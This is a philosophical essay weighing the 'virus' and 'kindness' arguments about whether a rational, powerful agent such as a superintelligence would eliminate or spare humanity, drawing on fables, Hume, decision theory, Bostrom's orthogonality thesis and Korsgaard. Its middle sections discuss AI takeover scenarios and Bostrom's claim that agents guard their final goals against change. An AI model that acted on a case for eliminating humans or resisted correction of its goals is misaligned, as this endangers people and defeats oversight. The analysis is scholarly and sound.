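# Would a Rational Agent Preserve Humanity or Eliminate It? The Virus Argument and the Kindness Argument

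## The two arguments and the imagined judge

Philosophers and storytellers have long asked how humanity would look to an outside judge that reasons well, knows the facts and has no loyalty to human beings. In the most severe version, the judge also has the power to decide whether humans go on existing. One common answer is that the judge would see a destructive organism and remove it, much as a computer program in the 1999 film *The Matrix* likens humanity to a virus. Another is that the judge would let humans live because it was kind, understood that killing them is wrong, or had some use for them. Critics of this more hopeful answer point to the way humans treat weaker species.

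The subject belongs to ethics, the study of what is good and how one should act, and to metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and whether reason can settle them. The imagined judge is an old literary device. Writers have cast it as a king of spirits, an assembly of horses, a congress of animals and, in a letter from 2023, a future artificial superintelligence.

### The arguments in steps

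The virus argument holds that humans spread at the expense of the living world as a pathogen does, so that a rational agent would eliminate them. Its steps are these:

- V1. Humans multiply and consume at the expense of the rest of the living world, much as a pathogen multiplies at the expense of its host.
- V2. Because they do so, the world is worse with humans in it than it would be without them.
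- V3. Anything whose existence makes the world worse is eliminable, meaning that an agent would be justified in ending its existence.
- V4. A rational agent that knows the facts, has the power and feels no loyalty to humans will see that humanity is eliminable, and will act on it.
- Conclusion: such an agent would eliminate humanity.

V1 is a comparison that biology can help check. V2 is a value judgment, and assessing it requires weighing the harm humans do to other creatures against whatever would vanish along with humans. Some people reject the basis for this judgment, arguing that human activity is as natural as a beaver's dam and no more deserving of condemnation. V3 needs substantial further support, because it is harder to justify ending a thing's existence than to call its existence bad. V4 then moves from a claim about justification to a prediction, which doesn't follow because an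 agent can be justified in doing something without wanting to do it.

The kindness argument reaches the opposite conclusion about the same agent:

- K1. A rational and much more powerful agent would have some reason to spare humans: it would care about them at least slightly, or see that killing them is wrong, or gain something from their survival.
- K2. Sparing humans would cost so powerful an agent very little.
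- K3. An agent that has some reason to spare humans, and would lose little by it, will spare them.
- Conclusion: such an agent would spare humanity.

K1 is easier to defend than it first appears, because only one of its three reasons has to hold. But an agent that keeps humans because they are useful has no reason to keep them once they stop being useful, and nobody would ordinarily call its motive kindness. Slight care protects humans only while K2 is true and protecting them doesn't conflict with anything the agent wants more.

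The two conclusions cannot both be true, but they can both be false, because each is a claim about what any agent of a certain type would do, and agents of that type might act differently from one another.

Against the kindness argument stands the asymmetry objection:

- A1. Humans are far more powerful than other animals and are not kind to them.
- A2. If beings as intelligent as humans are unkind to weaker species, then intelligence and power give no ground for expecting kindness.
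- A3. Those who refuse kindness to the weaker have no claim to kindness from the stronger.
- Conclusion: humans can neither expect kindness from a stronger agent nor claim it.

A2 is about evidence and A3 is about moral standing, and a person can accept either without the other. For example, a habitual thief may have no standing to complain of theft but still have excellent grounds to expect an honest neighbour not to steal the thief's bicycle.

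### Four questions and the terms they need

Much of the quarrel over the imagined judge comes from running together four questions:

- Is the existence of humans good, on balance?
- Would it be permissible to end it?
- Would some particular agent end it?
- Must every rational agent come to the same decision?

Suppose a landowner cheats the tenants and poisons the river, and everyone in the valley would be better off without this person. The landowner's presence is then a bad thing, but it doesn't follow that anyone may shoot the landowner, and most people would say that nobody may. Whether the landowner's heir will shoot anyway depends on what the heir wants and fears. If the heir does shoot, that doesn't prove that every clear-headed person in the same position would have.

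The American philosopher Todd May (2018) kept to several of these boundaries in a newspaper essay, *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* He tentatively suggested that a planet without humans might be a better one and that the loss of humans would still be a tragedy. He treated whether the species deserves to die out as a separate question. He offered no final answer on whether people now alive should end their lives to spare animals further suffering, but he pointed out that the living have much to lose, while people who never come into existence have no lives to give up. So a philosopher can lean towards something like V2 and still stop well short of V3.

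Whether human existence is good depends on what kind of value is meant. A thing has instrumental value if it is a means to something else, as a banknote is, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake, as many people think happiness is. Bees have instrumental value to an orchard owner, but that doesn't settle whether a bee's life also has final value. Similarly, a judge that asked only what humans are useful for might conclude that they are useless without having considered whether their lives have final value.

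Extinction also has two parts, which the philosopher Émile Torres calls Going Extinct and Being Extinct. Going Extinct is the process by which humanity ends, and Being Extinct is the state afterwards, in which there are no humans. A war that kills everyone and a universal decision to have no more children are very different processes that lead to the same state. Someone can therefore think that Being Extinct would be no great loss, or even an improvement, and still regard almost every realistic way of Going Extinct as a terrible wrong.

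Whether an act is permissible depends partly on who counts morally. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent, most adult humans are both, and a virus is neither. Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. People usually use the term to criticize those who discount the suffering of pigs or fish, but it also covers discounting the interests of humans. A judge with no loyalty to humans would give their interests no extra weight, but a judge that gave those interests no weight at all because they were human would be as speciesist as any defender of human privilege. The virus argument often starts with a judge who has no loyalty to humans but depends on one who gives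 their interests no weight.

Finally, "rational" has two senses. In the thin sense, an agent is rational if its beliefs and preferences are coherent and it takes effective means to its ends, whatever those ends are. In the thick sense, a rational agent also responds correctly to moral reasons. A careful embezzler can be rational in the thin sense but not in the thick one. V4 is tempting partly because it relies on both senses. It is a truism that an agent rational in the thin sense acts effectively, but only rationality in the thick sense gives the agent any reason to care whether humanity is eliminable.

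### Judges from the jinn to the animal congress

An early version of the trial appears in an encyclopedia of the sciences by the Brethren of Purity, an anonymous group of scholars in Basra, in southern Iraq, at the end of the tenth century. Lenn E. Goodman and Richard McGregor prepared the Institute of Ismaili Studies' modern edition, *The Case of the Animals versus Man Before the King of the Jinn*. In the story, humans of many races and religions are shipwrecked on an island where the king of the jinn, the spirits of Islamic tradition, holds court. They begin to trap and harness the animals there. The animals, who can speak, complain to the king, and he summons both sides.

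The animals accuse the humans of cruelty, which stems from the humans' belief that they are the animals' rightful masters. McGregor (2016), in *Animal Accusers and the Rhetoric of Suffering*, quotes the testimony at length. The ass describes being beaten about the face while carrying loads of brick and iron, and asks where the humans' mercy is. The ram describes lambs torn from their mothers and slaughtered. The humans reply that they feed, shelter and doctor their animals, as only an owner would. The animals' spokesman answers that Greeks, Persians, Arabs and Turks all enslave one another whenever they can, so enslaving a creature does not prove superiority to it.

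The humans win in the end. A man from the Hijaz, in western Arabia, points out that prophets, sages and saints arise only among humans, and the animals drop their case. Yet the jackal has already used the same saints as evidence that humans are not the better company, since the holiest people leave human society to live in the wilderness beside the beasts of prey. On McGregor's reading, the court recognises only a potential superiority, which humans should struggle to realise and which does not entitle them to abuse animals. Scholars dispute how far the ending vindicates the humans. Loevy (2018), in *The Ikhwan al-Safa’'s Animal Accusers*, argues on philosophical and historical grounds for rethinking the received interpretation, and holds that the animals' arguments keep their force whatever the outcome of the trial.

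No one in this plot proposes getting rid of the humans. The court deals with rank and treatment. The fable is therefore much more an ancestor of the asymmetry objection, which lists what the strong do to the weak, than of the virus argument.

Extermination became part of the question in 1726, with Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*. The judges are the Houyhnhnms, a nation of horses governed wholly by reason, who share their country with the Yahoos, filthy and violent brutes in human shape. At a grand assembly, the Houyhnhnms resume the only debate their country has ever had, which is whether to exterminate the Yahoos. The speakers in favour complain that Yahoos secretly milk the Houyhnhnms' cows, kill their cats and trample their oats. They add that Yahoos are not native to the land, since two of them appeared on a mountain long ago and their offspring soon overran the country. This comes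 close to V1, an alien organism multiplying at its host's expense, and predates the germ theory of disease by more than a century.

The Houyhnhnm who has taken in Gulliver, the book's English narrator, offers the assembly a gentler plan. He proposes castrating the young Yahoos, which would make them tamer and end the species within a generation without any killing, and breeding asses in the meantime. In the terms set out above, he keeps Being Extinct and changes the manner of Going Extinct. He favors asses only because they are more useful, since an ass can work at five years old and a Yahoo only at twelve. Nobody in the debate, as Gulliver reports it, asks whether a Yahoo's life has any value to the Yahoo.

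He learned the method from Gulliver, who had told him that the English castrate horses. He reacted with "noble resentment" at such savagery when he first heard of it. The episode illustrates the asymmetry objection well, except that here the rational judge copies the cruelty he has condemned.

Swift records no vote on the Yahoos as a whole, only a decision about Gulliver. The assembly takes offence at his host for keeping a Yahoo in the family as if he were more than a brute, and Gulliver has to leave the country. Even this decision is an exhortation, because the Houyhnhnms have no notion of compelling a rational creature. They think anyone who disobeys reason gives up the claim to be rational. That is a thick sense of the word, or at least an attempt at one, and it makes it odd that perfectly rational creatures have had to reopen a debate. A satire cannot show what such creatures would decide,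 but Swift's vividly shows how easily a judge can present its own convenience as reason.

In *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*, Toby Svoboda (2022) makes humans the judges of another species. An orbital probe finds a distant planet, rich in living things, where one dominant species is causing a mass extinction. Further data rule out possible excuses. The species is intelligent, understands the danger, and could avert catastrophe through substantial but manageable sacrifices. Its powerful members prefer short-term benefits to themselves, and most of the rest do not much care. Svoboda invites readers to judge this species before he draws the parallel with *Homo sapiens*. This keeps loyalty to humanity out of the judgment without requiring readers to imagine an alien mind, because they apply their own standards and do not know at first that they are judging themselves.

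Svoboda says that if creatures like rodents had wrecked the planet in the story, we would find it deeply unfortunate but would not blame them, because they are not plausible moral agents. The selfish individuals on the planet are morally at fault, but they need not be irrational in the thin sense, because someone who aims only at personal well-being may choose effective means to it while others face catastrophe. The verdict is condemnation without punishment. Svoboda's position is a form of philosophical misanthropy, a negative judgment of humanity's collective moral condition that need not involve hating anyone.

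In Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, the philosopher Ian James Kidd says the observers in Svoboda's book are visiting extraterrestrial scientists, and compares them with the judges in Todd May's *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024). May opens his book by asking what a world congress of animals would say about humankind. He expects that "we would not fare so well", as Daily Philosophy quotes him, and that the animals might condemn humans to the extinction humans are inflicting on so many of them.

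This court does pass the sentence that the virus argument supports, but its members are the injured parties, whereas the king of the jinn had no stake in the quarrel. Victims may be entirely right about what they have suffered and still be a poor guide to what an agent with neither loyalty nor grievance would decide. May himself does not endorse the court's sentence. In Literary Hub, shortly before the book came out, he suggested that it might be better if people stopped having children and let the species die out, but he stressed the "might" and called the question open.

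Humans invented all of these judges. May concedes in his 2018 essay that the whole discussion takes place from a human viewpoint, and that even asking whether the disappearance of humans would be a tragedy requires a framework of values restricted to human beings. The jinn, the horses and the congress can show people what their own standards imply when applied impartially, but they are not evidence that a mind that started without those standards would reach them by reasoning.

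## Whether reason alone settles what an agent values

The conclusions of the virus argument and the kindness argument are meant to apply to every rational agent. An agent's actions depend on its beliefs and desires, and the imagined judge already knows the facts. For every such judge to reach the same decision, good reasoning must also settle what the judge wants. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that reasoning can't do this, and Immanuel Kant argued that it can. Philosophers are still divided along similar lines.

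### Hume's scratched finger

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume described two uses of reason, which are working out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovering causes and effects. He argued that neither moves people to act unless they already care about something. A merchant adds up an account in order to pay a debt or go to market, and the total would not lead the merchant to do anything if the merchant wanted nothing. Similarly, knowing that one thing causes another does not move someone who is indifferent to both. Hume concluded that reason is the "slave of the passions", and his "passions" included desires and aversions as well as emotions.

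Hume held that a passion cannot be true or false because it doesn't represent anything. Anger, like thirst, is a state a person is in, not a claim about the world that reasoning could show to be false. He allowed only two senses in which a passion can be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, the mistake is in the judgment, not the passion. Without such a mistake, no preference is contrary to reason. Hume's most famous example is preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, but he immediately added that it is equally consistent with reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness.

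The two examples cover both verdicts on humanity. A judge could let every human die to avoid a scratch, or ruin itself to save one human from a moment's discomfort, without making an error of reasoning.

Facts still matter a great deal on this account. Hume says that he may want a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, but that he stops wanting it when someone convinces him he is wrong. Similarly, a judge that wants humans gone only because it thinks forests cannot recover while they are around would drop the plan on learning that forests can. But correcting its beliefs would not change the aim of a judge that simply wants humans gone, because that desire doesn't depend on a mistaken belief.

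Hume also explained why people so often credit reason with what desire has done. Some desires, including benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. Readers could make the same mistake about the judges in the stories, because a judge that passes sentence without anger seems to have no desires in the matter. If Hume is right, reasoning alone cannot produce the judge's decision.

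### Coherent preferences and their mirror images

Decision theory, which studies how an agent's choices should fit together with its beliefs and desires, gives Hume's point an exact form. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four, which in words are:

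- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. It prefers one of them or ranks them equal.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B comes between A and C in the ranking, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent ranks exactly equal to B.
- Independence: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, it still does so after mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both.

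Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets these conditions if and only if one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. It now has what it started with and less money, and a trader can repeat the swaps.

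If an agent meets the four conditions, an agent with exactly the opposite preferences meets them too. The reversed agent can still compare any two options, and its ranking has no circles because it is the original ranking in reverse order. A gamble that tied with the middle option still does, because reversing preferences leaves ties unchanged. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options still doesn't affect which one the agent prefers. The reversal multiplies every utility by −1, so every expected utility changes sign and the best option becomes the worst.

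Imagine a friend and an enemy of humanity who rank three outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Friend's utility | Enemy's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity flourishes | 1 | −1 |
| A small remnant survives | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Humanity dies out | 0 | 0 |

Both agents are indifferent between a guaranteed remnant and a gamble with a 75% chance that humanity flourishes and a 25% chance that it dies out. If the chance of flourishing rises to 80%, the friend takes the gamble, which it values at 0.8 against 0.75 for the remnant, while the enemy takes the remnant, which it values at −0.75 against −0.8 for the gamble. The two agree about every fact and probability, and no trader can exploit either for a guaranteed profit. A third agent that didn't care what happens to humans could assign all three outcomes the same value and be just as coherent.

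The French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate Independence, one of these conditions, without seeming irrational. But dropping a condition wouldn't help either the virus argument or the kindness argument, because a weaker standard allows more kinds of agent and both arguments need a stronger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers do want a stronger standard, because almost any behaviour can pass as coherent under a suitable description of the options. One of their proposals is to limit which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. That would not separate the friend from the enemy, because they care about the same differences and only rank the outcomes in opposite orders. A rule that excluded the enemy alone would have to include the judgment that human survival is good, which is the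 point in dispute.

Rationality in the thin sense therefore supports neither conclusion. Even a slight kindness towards humans, which some writers expect of a powerful agent, is a preference that a coherent agent may have or lack.

### Intelligence and final goals

Even a fairly dim agent can be coherent, and coherence does not rule out an agent hostile to humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that great intelligence does not rule one out either. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) puts forward the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He thought a machine could have a great deal of this skill and want only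 to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

Bostrom allowed for exceptions. A very simple mind might not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal that is simple enough to work with and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Preserving humanity and eliminating humanity both meet these conditions.

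Armstrong's main argument spells out what anyone who denies the thesis must believe. If there is some goal that no highly effective agent could have, then a society that badly wanted to build a highly effective agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and vast resources. Neither training nor evolution could produce one. A rich and determined society could not pursue the goal effectively itself either, since a society is also a kind of agent. He thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature, and it is hard to disagree when the goal is destructive.

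He also points out that scientists vary morally, from the humane Charles Darwin and the vindictive Isaac Newton to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. On the other side, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception (reported in Dung 2024, *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*). The first examples show that brilliance and cruelty can go together, and Aaronson's observation suggests that they don't often. But all these people had broadly human emotions, so the pattern may not extend to a mind of another kind.

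Aaronson also objects that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice can't regard education and enlightenment as means of moral improvement. Bentham's Bulldog (2023) quotes this objection at the start of a challenge to the thesis in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. The objection seems too strong, because education can improve people who already care about others by correcting their beliefs about who suffers and why. Hume would have expected this, and would also have expected education to fail with somebody who doesn't care.

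Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) raise a more serious difficulty in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether the goal is worth having. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but doubt that an agent with only that kind could threaten humanity. To become dangerous, a machine built to win at the board game Go would have to be able to think about matters outside the game, for instance that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think these things would be unable to think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

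The same question applies to the imagined judge. If it can survey and judge the whole human record, it can surely examine its own goals too.

Dung replies that being able to reflect on a goal is different from having a motive to change it. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning, so it allows for a machine that writes superb ethics papers and wants only to make paperclips. That machine has good reason to keep its goal, because if it stopped wanting paperclips it would make fewer of them. Bostrom had already argued that agents with very different final goals will usually want to protect those goals from change, though he listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

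This answer works well for an agent with one clear, fixed goal, but less well for an agent whose goals are vague or conflicting, because that agent has to reflect to find out what it wants. Humans are like this, and Dung accepts that intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines but not in people. How far reflection would change a judge's goals therefore depends on what kind of mind the judge has.

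The philosopher Peter Railton, in a 2020 paper that Dung discusses, proposes that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to morally relevant features may have a common basis. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, an artificial mind with high general intelligence might also be sensitive to morality, and removing that sensitivity might damage its intelligence. Railton is describing what usually happens, and he doesn't claim that every superintelligence must be moral.

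Dung's counter-evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. A system can become very good at maximising almost any reward, including a pointless one. For example, some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points. Dung leaves open whether so wide a range of rewards could also produce all the abilities a superintelligence would need. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, warn that people tend to assume, without saying so, that a more capable machine will be a more moral one. The evidence does not justify this assumption, but it does not show that capability and morality are unconnected either.

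### From one's own ends to the value of others

Kantians think that Hume and Bostrom have described cleverness and left out a large part of reason. In the best-known modern version of their argument, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to show that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to morality. Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures she gave in 1992, builds on Kant's command to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" has a special meaning here. It is the capacity to set oneself ends by rational choice, so a being from another planet could have it. The argument runs as follows:

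1. A reflective being can't simply follow its impulses. It can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives a reason to act, and it needs an answer before it can go ahead.
2. When it chooses an end, it therefore treats that end as good.
3. The things it chooses are not good in themselves. It would not find them good if it had no desires and interests.
4. It treats things as important because they are important to it, and in doing so it treats itself as important.
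5. What it values in itself is its nature as a being that needs reasons and is the source of them. If it placed no value on that, it would have no reasons and could not act at all.
6. Other beings have the same nature, so it must value that nature in them as well.

The first five steps trace any end, however trivial, back to the worth of whoever chose it. If all six are sound, a judge that destroys humanity for some end destroys what it must value in order to have ends. Korsgaard adds that alien scientists would share our most general ideas of what is good and right, because to investigate anything they must have asked what they ought to believe. Their particular answers might differ from ours, but she expects "a kind of convergence" once we see what problems they were trying to solve.

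The judge in the virus argument can resist at step 3. It condemns humans for the sake of the living world, and it may well think that forests and whales have final value whether or not anybody cares about them. If so, its caring is not what makes them good, and it cannot infer its own value from theirs. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, rejects this view and holds that valuing comes first and explains value. She may be right, but many philosophers disagree with her, and the judge could do so too without being incoherent.

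Her readers have also objected, at step 4, that the source of a thing's value need not be valuable itself. Korsgaard now answers that we show that we value people by caring about the things they care about. If I pursue my own interests only because they are mine, I am treating myself as someone who matters. This is persuasive, but it shows only that the agent counts its own interests, which an enemy of humanity could admit.

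David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) attacks step 5 and all similar attempts to derive norms from the nature of action. Even if nobody can be an agent without valuing their own rational nature, Enoch imagines someone who is content to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without that commitment, and who asks why they should care about being an agent instead. Defenders of the Kantian approach, including Luca Ferrero, respond that agency is inescapable. Asking for a reason is already an exercise of agency, so the shmagent can't ask the question from outside it. Enoch answers that being unable to escape agency doesn't give anyone a reason to care about its norms, just as being unable to leave a game doesn't give a player a reason to care about winning.

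The imagined judge poses a more practical problem, because it need not ask the shmagent's question or any other. Bostrom suggests that a highly intelligent system could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Such a system might plan superbly without ever asking whether its impulses were reasons, and Korsgaard's argument would then not apply to it.

The last step is the hardest. I have to treat my rational nature as a source of reasons for me, and consistency obliges me to admit that yours is a source of reasons for you. It doesn't follow that yours is a source of reasons for me. Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone doesn't establish this, so she draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no private language. As she reads it, a word has meaning only if there is a right and a wrong way to use it, so it must be possible in principle for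 others to learn the rule. She argues that reasons also involve a standard that one can fail to meet, so it must be possible for others to share them.

She gives the example of a person calling your name in the street. If you walk on, you are ignoring them, and you will probably feel you owe them an excuse. When other people speak to you, their words enter your thinking whether you want them to or not. She concludes that we seem to need a reason to disregard other people's reasons, but no special reason to take them into account.

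It describes life among human beings well, but an agent can understand someone's reason without sharing it. A chess player understands why the opponent wants to save the queen, and that understanding helps the player take it. Similarly, a judge that spoke every human language could understand every plea for mercy without seeing any reason to grant it.

Sharon Street (2009), in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, takes the objection to its limit with an "ideally coherent Caligula", an example borrowed from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. This version of the Roman emperor wants above all to make others suffer, knows all the facts and has no conflicts among his values. Street concludes that he would have reason to be cruel, although everyone else would have excellent reason to stop him. Caligula can accept Korsgaard's argument through step 5, treating his own ends as a source of reasons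 for himself, and reject the rest. A Kantian has to reply that he is incoherent after all, because he treats reasons as private when they are by nature shared. This reply is only as strong as the comparison between reasons and meanings, and the chess player remains a problem for that comparison.

*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, a recent article in the journal *Dialogue*, offers a different reading. On this reading, every agent values its identity as a potential citizen in a kingdom of ends, rather than freedom in itself. Kant used that term for a community of beings who respect one another's purposes. This reading would make step 6 easier, since nobody can be a citizen alone. But an agent like Caligula would never have thought of himself as a fellow citizen, so the difficulty comes up earlier in the argument.

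If Korsgaard's argument works, the judge has a reason to respect human beings. But she says that a person who hears their name may still decide that other reasons outweigh the one they have just received, and that the deeper laws of morality need not always override an agent's other commitments. So her argument, as it stands, would make human lives count in the judge's decision without guaranteeing that they outweigh its other reasons.

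It is also unclear whom the argument covers. Newborn babies do not step back from their impulses to ask whether these are reasons, and neither do some people with severe brain damage or advanced dementia. If the capacity for rational choice is what matters, protecting them requires a further argument, as does protecting almost every other animal. Kant thought that animals were not ends in themselves. Korsgaard agrees with him that only humans are rational and moral animals, by which she means that only humans can be morally good or evil, not that they are nobler than other animals. But she argues that regarding ourselves as ends in ourselves partly means thinking that our natural interests are worth satisfying, and that other animals are also ends in themselves in this sense.

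The wider version would protect infants along with everyone else. But if the interests of hens and tuna also count, the judge has to consider what humans do to them, and so has to address the complaint on which the virus argument depends. The narrower version avoids that complaint only by leaving some humans unprotected.

### Whether moral truth would change the judge's mind

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, can argue more directly that a mind that reasons far better than ours might discover these truths, as it might discover new theorems, and then act on them. The mathematician Olle Häggström has set out the assumptions behind this hope, and Dung restates them. The first two are that objective moral truths exist and that a good enough reasoner can know them. The third, which philosophers call moral internalism, is that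 anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Together these seem to imply that a superintelligence would have to be motivated by morality.

Each assumption has many supporters. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards its opposite, externalism. Dung points out that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the combination the argument requires is probably less popular than one would expect from the separate figures.

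A judge might find the moral truths without being moved by them, or might not find them at all, because intelligence might not be enough. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a realist about reasons, gives the example of a driver who doesn't believe that the risk of killing a pedestrian is any reason to turn the wheel. Sometimes the missing belief follows from others that such a person holds, and then an argument could persuade them. But Korsgaard reports that Scanlon told her he doesn't think argument can lead people to every reason in this way. If he is right, a flawless reasoner who started without certain moral beliefs might never acquire them.

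The usual test case for whether moral judgments must motivate is the amoralist, who can say exactly what morality requires and doesn't care. The strictest internalists deny that this person is really making moral judgments. They think the amoralist uses moral words without fully meaning them, much as an atheist might explain which foods a religion considers sinful. Dung observes that this is no comfort. A machine could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and the internalist would only conclude that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgment. Many internalists hold a weaker view anyway, for example that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a strange mind might not meet that condition.

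The realist can insist that grasping a moral truth takes more than learning which sentences to utter, and that an agent who fully understood what it is to kill a person could not do it lightly. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. He says the orthogonality thesis could still hold, because an agent might be superb at planning yet lack the faculty needed to understand those facts. He compares such an agent to Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he can still be very good at getting what he wants.

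So it matters which facts we mean when we say the judge "knows the facts". If we mean only ordinary facts, such as how many species humans have driven out and what it feels like to be a calf in a crate, the judge could know all of them and still want anything. If we also mean moral facts, and the judge always acts on them, then the judge will do what is right. But that follows from how we described the judge, and it doesn't tell us whether sparing humanity is right.

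People who expect moral insight to save humanity tend to assume that reason alone settles what an agent values. *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay published by Oxford University Press, calls this optimism "illicitly anthropocentric". The essay sketches one way in which very different minds might come to agree. Any agent can pursue its goals better if it understands the world, so every rational agent has a use for knowledge. In seeking to understand the universe completely, such agents might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and the discovery might transform what they want. But humans might have no part in that purpose. Machines carefully designed to be friendly might one day conclude that humans do not matter, and set them aside with regret. In that case, trying to make a powerful agent fully rational could leave humans worse off than not trying at all.

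Müller and Cannon go further and say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. They don't endorse this view, and they note that such an extinction might harm no human being, but they think a superintelligent being might arrive at it. A less drastic possibility is that richer and more complex minds count for more. That might justify ranking humans above cattle, but it would also rank them below any being with a richer mind. Bernard Williams thought that humans faced with such a judgment could reasonably side with their own kind. That would give them a reason to resist, but it wouldn't give the superintelligent being a reason to change its mind.

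Moral realism therefore doesn't favor the kindness argument over the virus argument. If the judge is rational in the thick sense, it will spare or eliminate humanity depending on which is right. That depends on what humans do to the rest of the living world, what their own lives are worth, and whether any answer to those questions could justify killing them.

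## Whether humans resemble a virus

The virus argument starts from a claim about biology, and its best-known statement comes from a fictional villain. In *The Matrix*, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Matrix, The*, intelligent machines farm humans as living batteries and keep their minds in a simulation of 1999. Agent Smith, the leader of the machines' software agents, tells a captured rebel that he tried to classify humans and found that they behave unlike other mammals. He says every mammal "instinctively develops a natural equilibrium" with its surroundings, but humans move into an area, multiply until they have used up every natural resource, and survive only by spreading to another area, as a virus does. In the *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript*, he then calls humans "a plague" and the machines "the cure."

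Smith is a poor example of an impartial judge. Acton Institute's *The Matrix anthropology* quotes him going on to say that he hates the Matrix. The machines he serves also draw their power from human bodies, so they can't eliminate humanity without losing that power. But two people with scientific or medical training have seriously made similar comparisons.

The English scientist James Lovelock is known for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life. In *Gaia: The Practical Science of Planetary Medicine* (1991), he wrote that humans behave in some ways like disease-causing microbes or tumour cells. He added that an infection can end in four ways: the host destroys the invader, the infection becomes chronic, the invader destroys the host, or the two come to benefit each other.

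Lovelock called humanity "Earth's infection" in a 2009 book, according to Live Science's *Die, Humans! Is Mother Nature Sick of Us?*, but he compared the Earth's condition to polycythaemia, an excess of red blood cells. Residua's *Polyanthroponemia* (2009) quotes his name for the planetary version, in which humans "overpopulate until they do more harm than good". Unlike an infection, polycythaemia involves the body's own cells, and a doctor treats it by drawing off some blood. Lovelock's advice in *I speak for the Earth* is similarly moderate. He presents himself as the "shop steward" of all life other than humans and asks people to limit their use of cars, cattle and chainsaws.

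The American physician Warren Hern went further. He diagnosed humanity as a cancer and, as University of Colorado Boulder (2022) reports, denied that this was hyperbole, metaphor or analogy. Mind Matters (2023) quotes him on the signs of malignancy he learned at medical school. With one that he adds for cities, his main criteria are these:

- Rapid, uncontrolled growth. Human numbers almost quadrupled in the twentieth century, so this fits the recent past well.
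- Invasion and destruction of neighbouring tissue, which for Hern means ecosystems. This is the closest match, because farms and cities directly replace forests and marshes.
- Metastasis, or the colonisation of distant sites. Humans have done this, but so have rats, starlings and dandelions.
- Loss of differentiation. Cancer cells lose the specialised form of the tissue they came from, and a text on the Pelican Web site describes them as "without form". Human societies mostly go the other way, since a growing city has more and more kinds of work in it.
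- Resistance to death. Cities do seldom disappear, though the people in them still die.

Pathologists use such signs to tell a malignant growth from a harmless one, but several of the signs also apply to any species that successfully colonises new ground. Hern also wrote his diagnosis for humans to read, in the hope that they would change course, whereas a tumour cannot understand a diagnosis or change its behaviour in response.

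### Exponential and logistic growth

Smith and Hern both rely on a claim about how human populations grow. If each animal adds, on average, the same amount to the herd every year however large the herd is, growth is exponential:

dN/dt = rN, which gives N(t) = N₀e^(rt)

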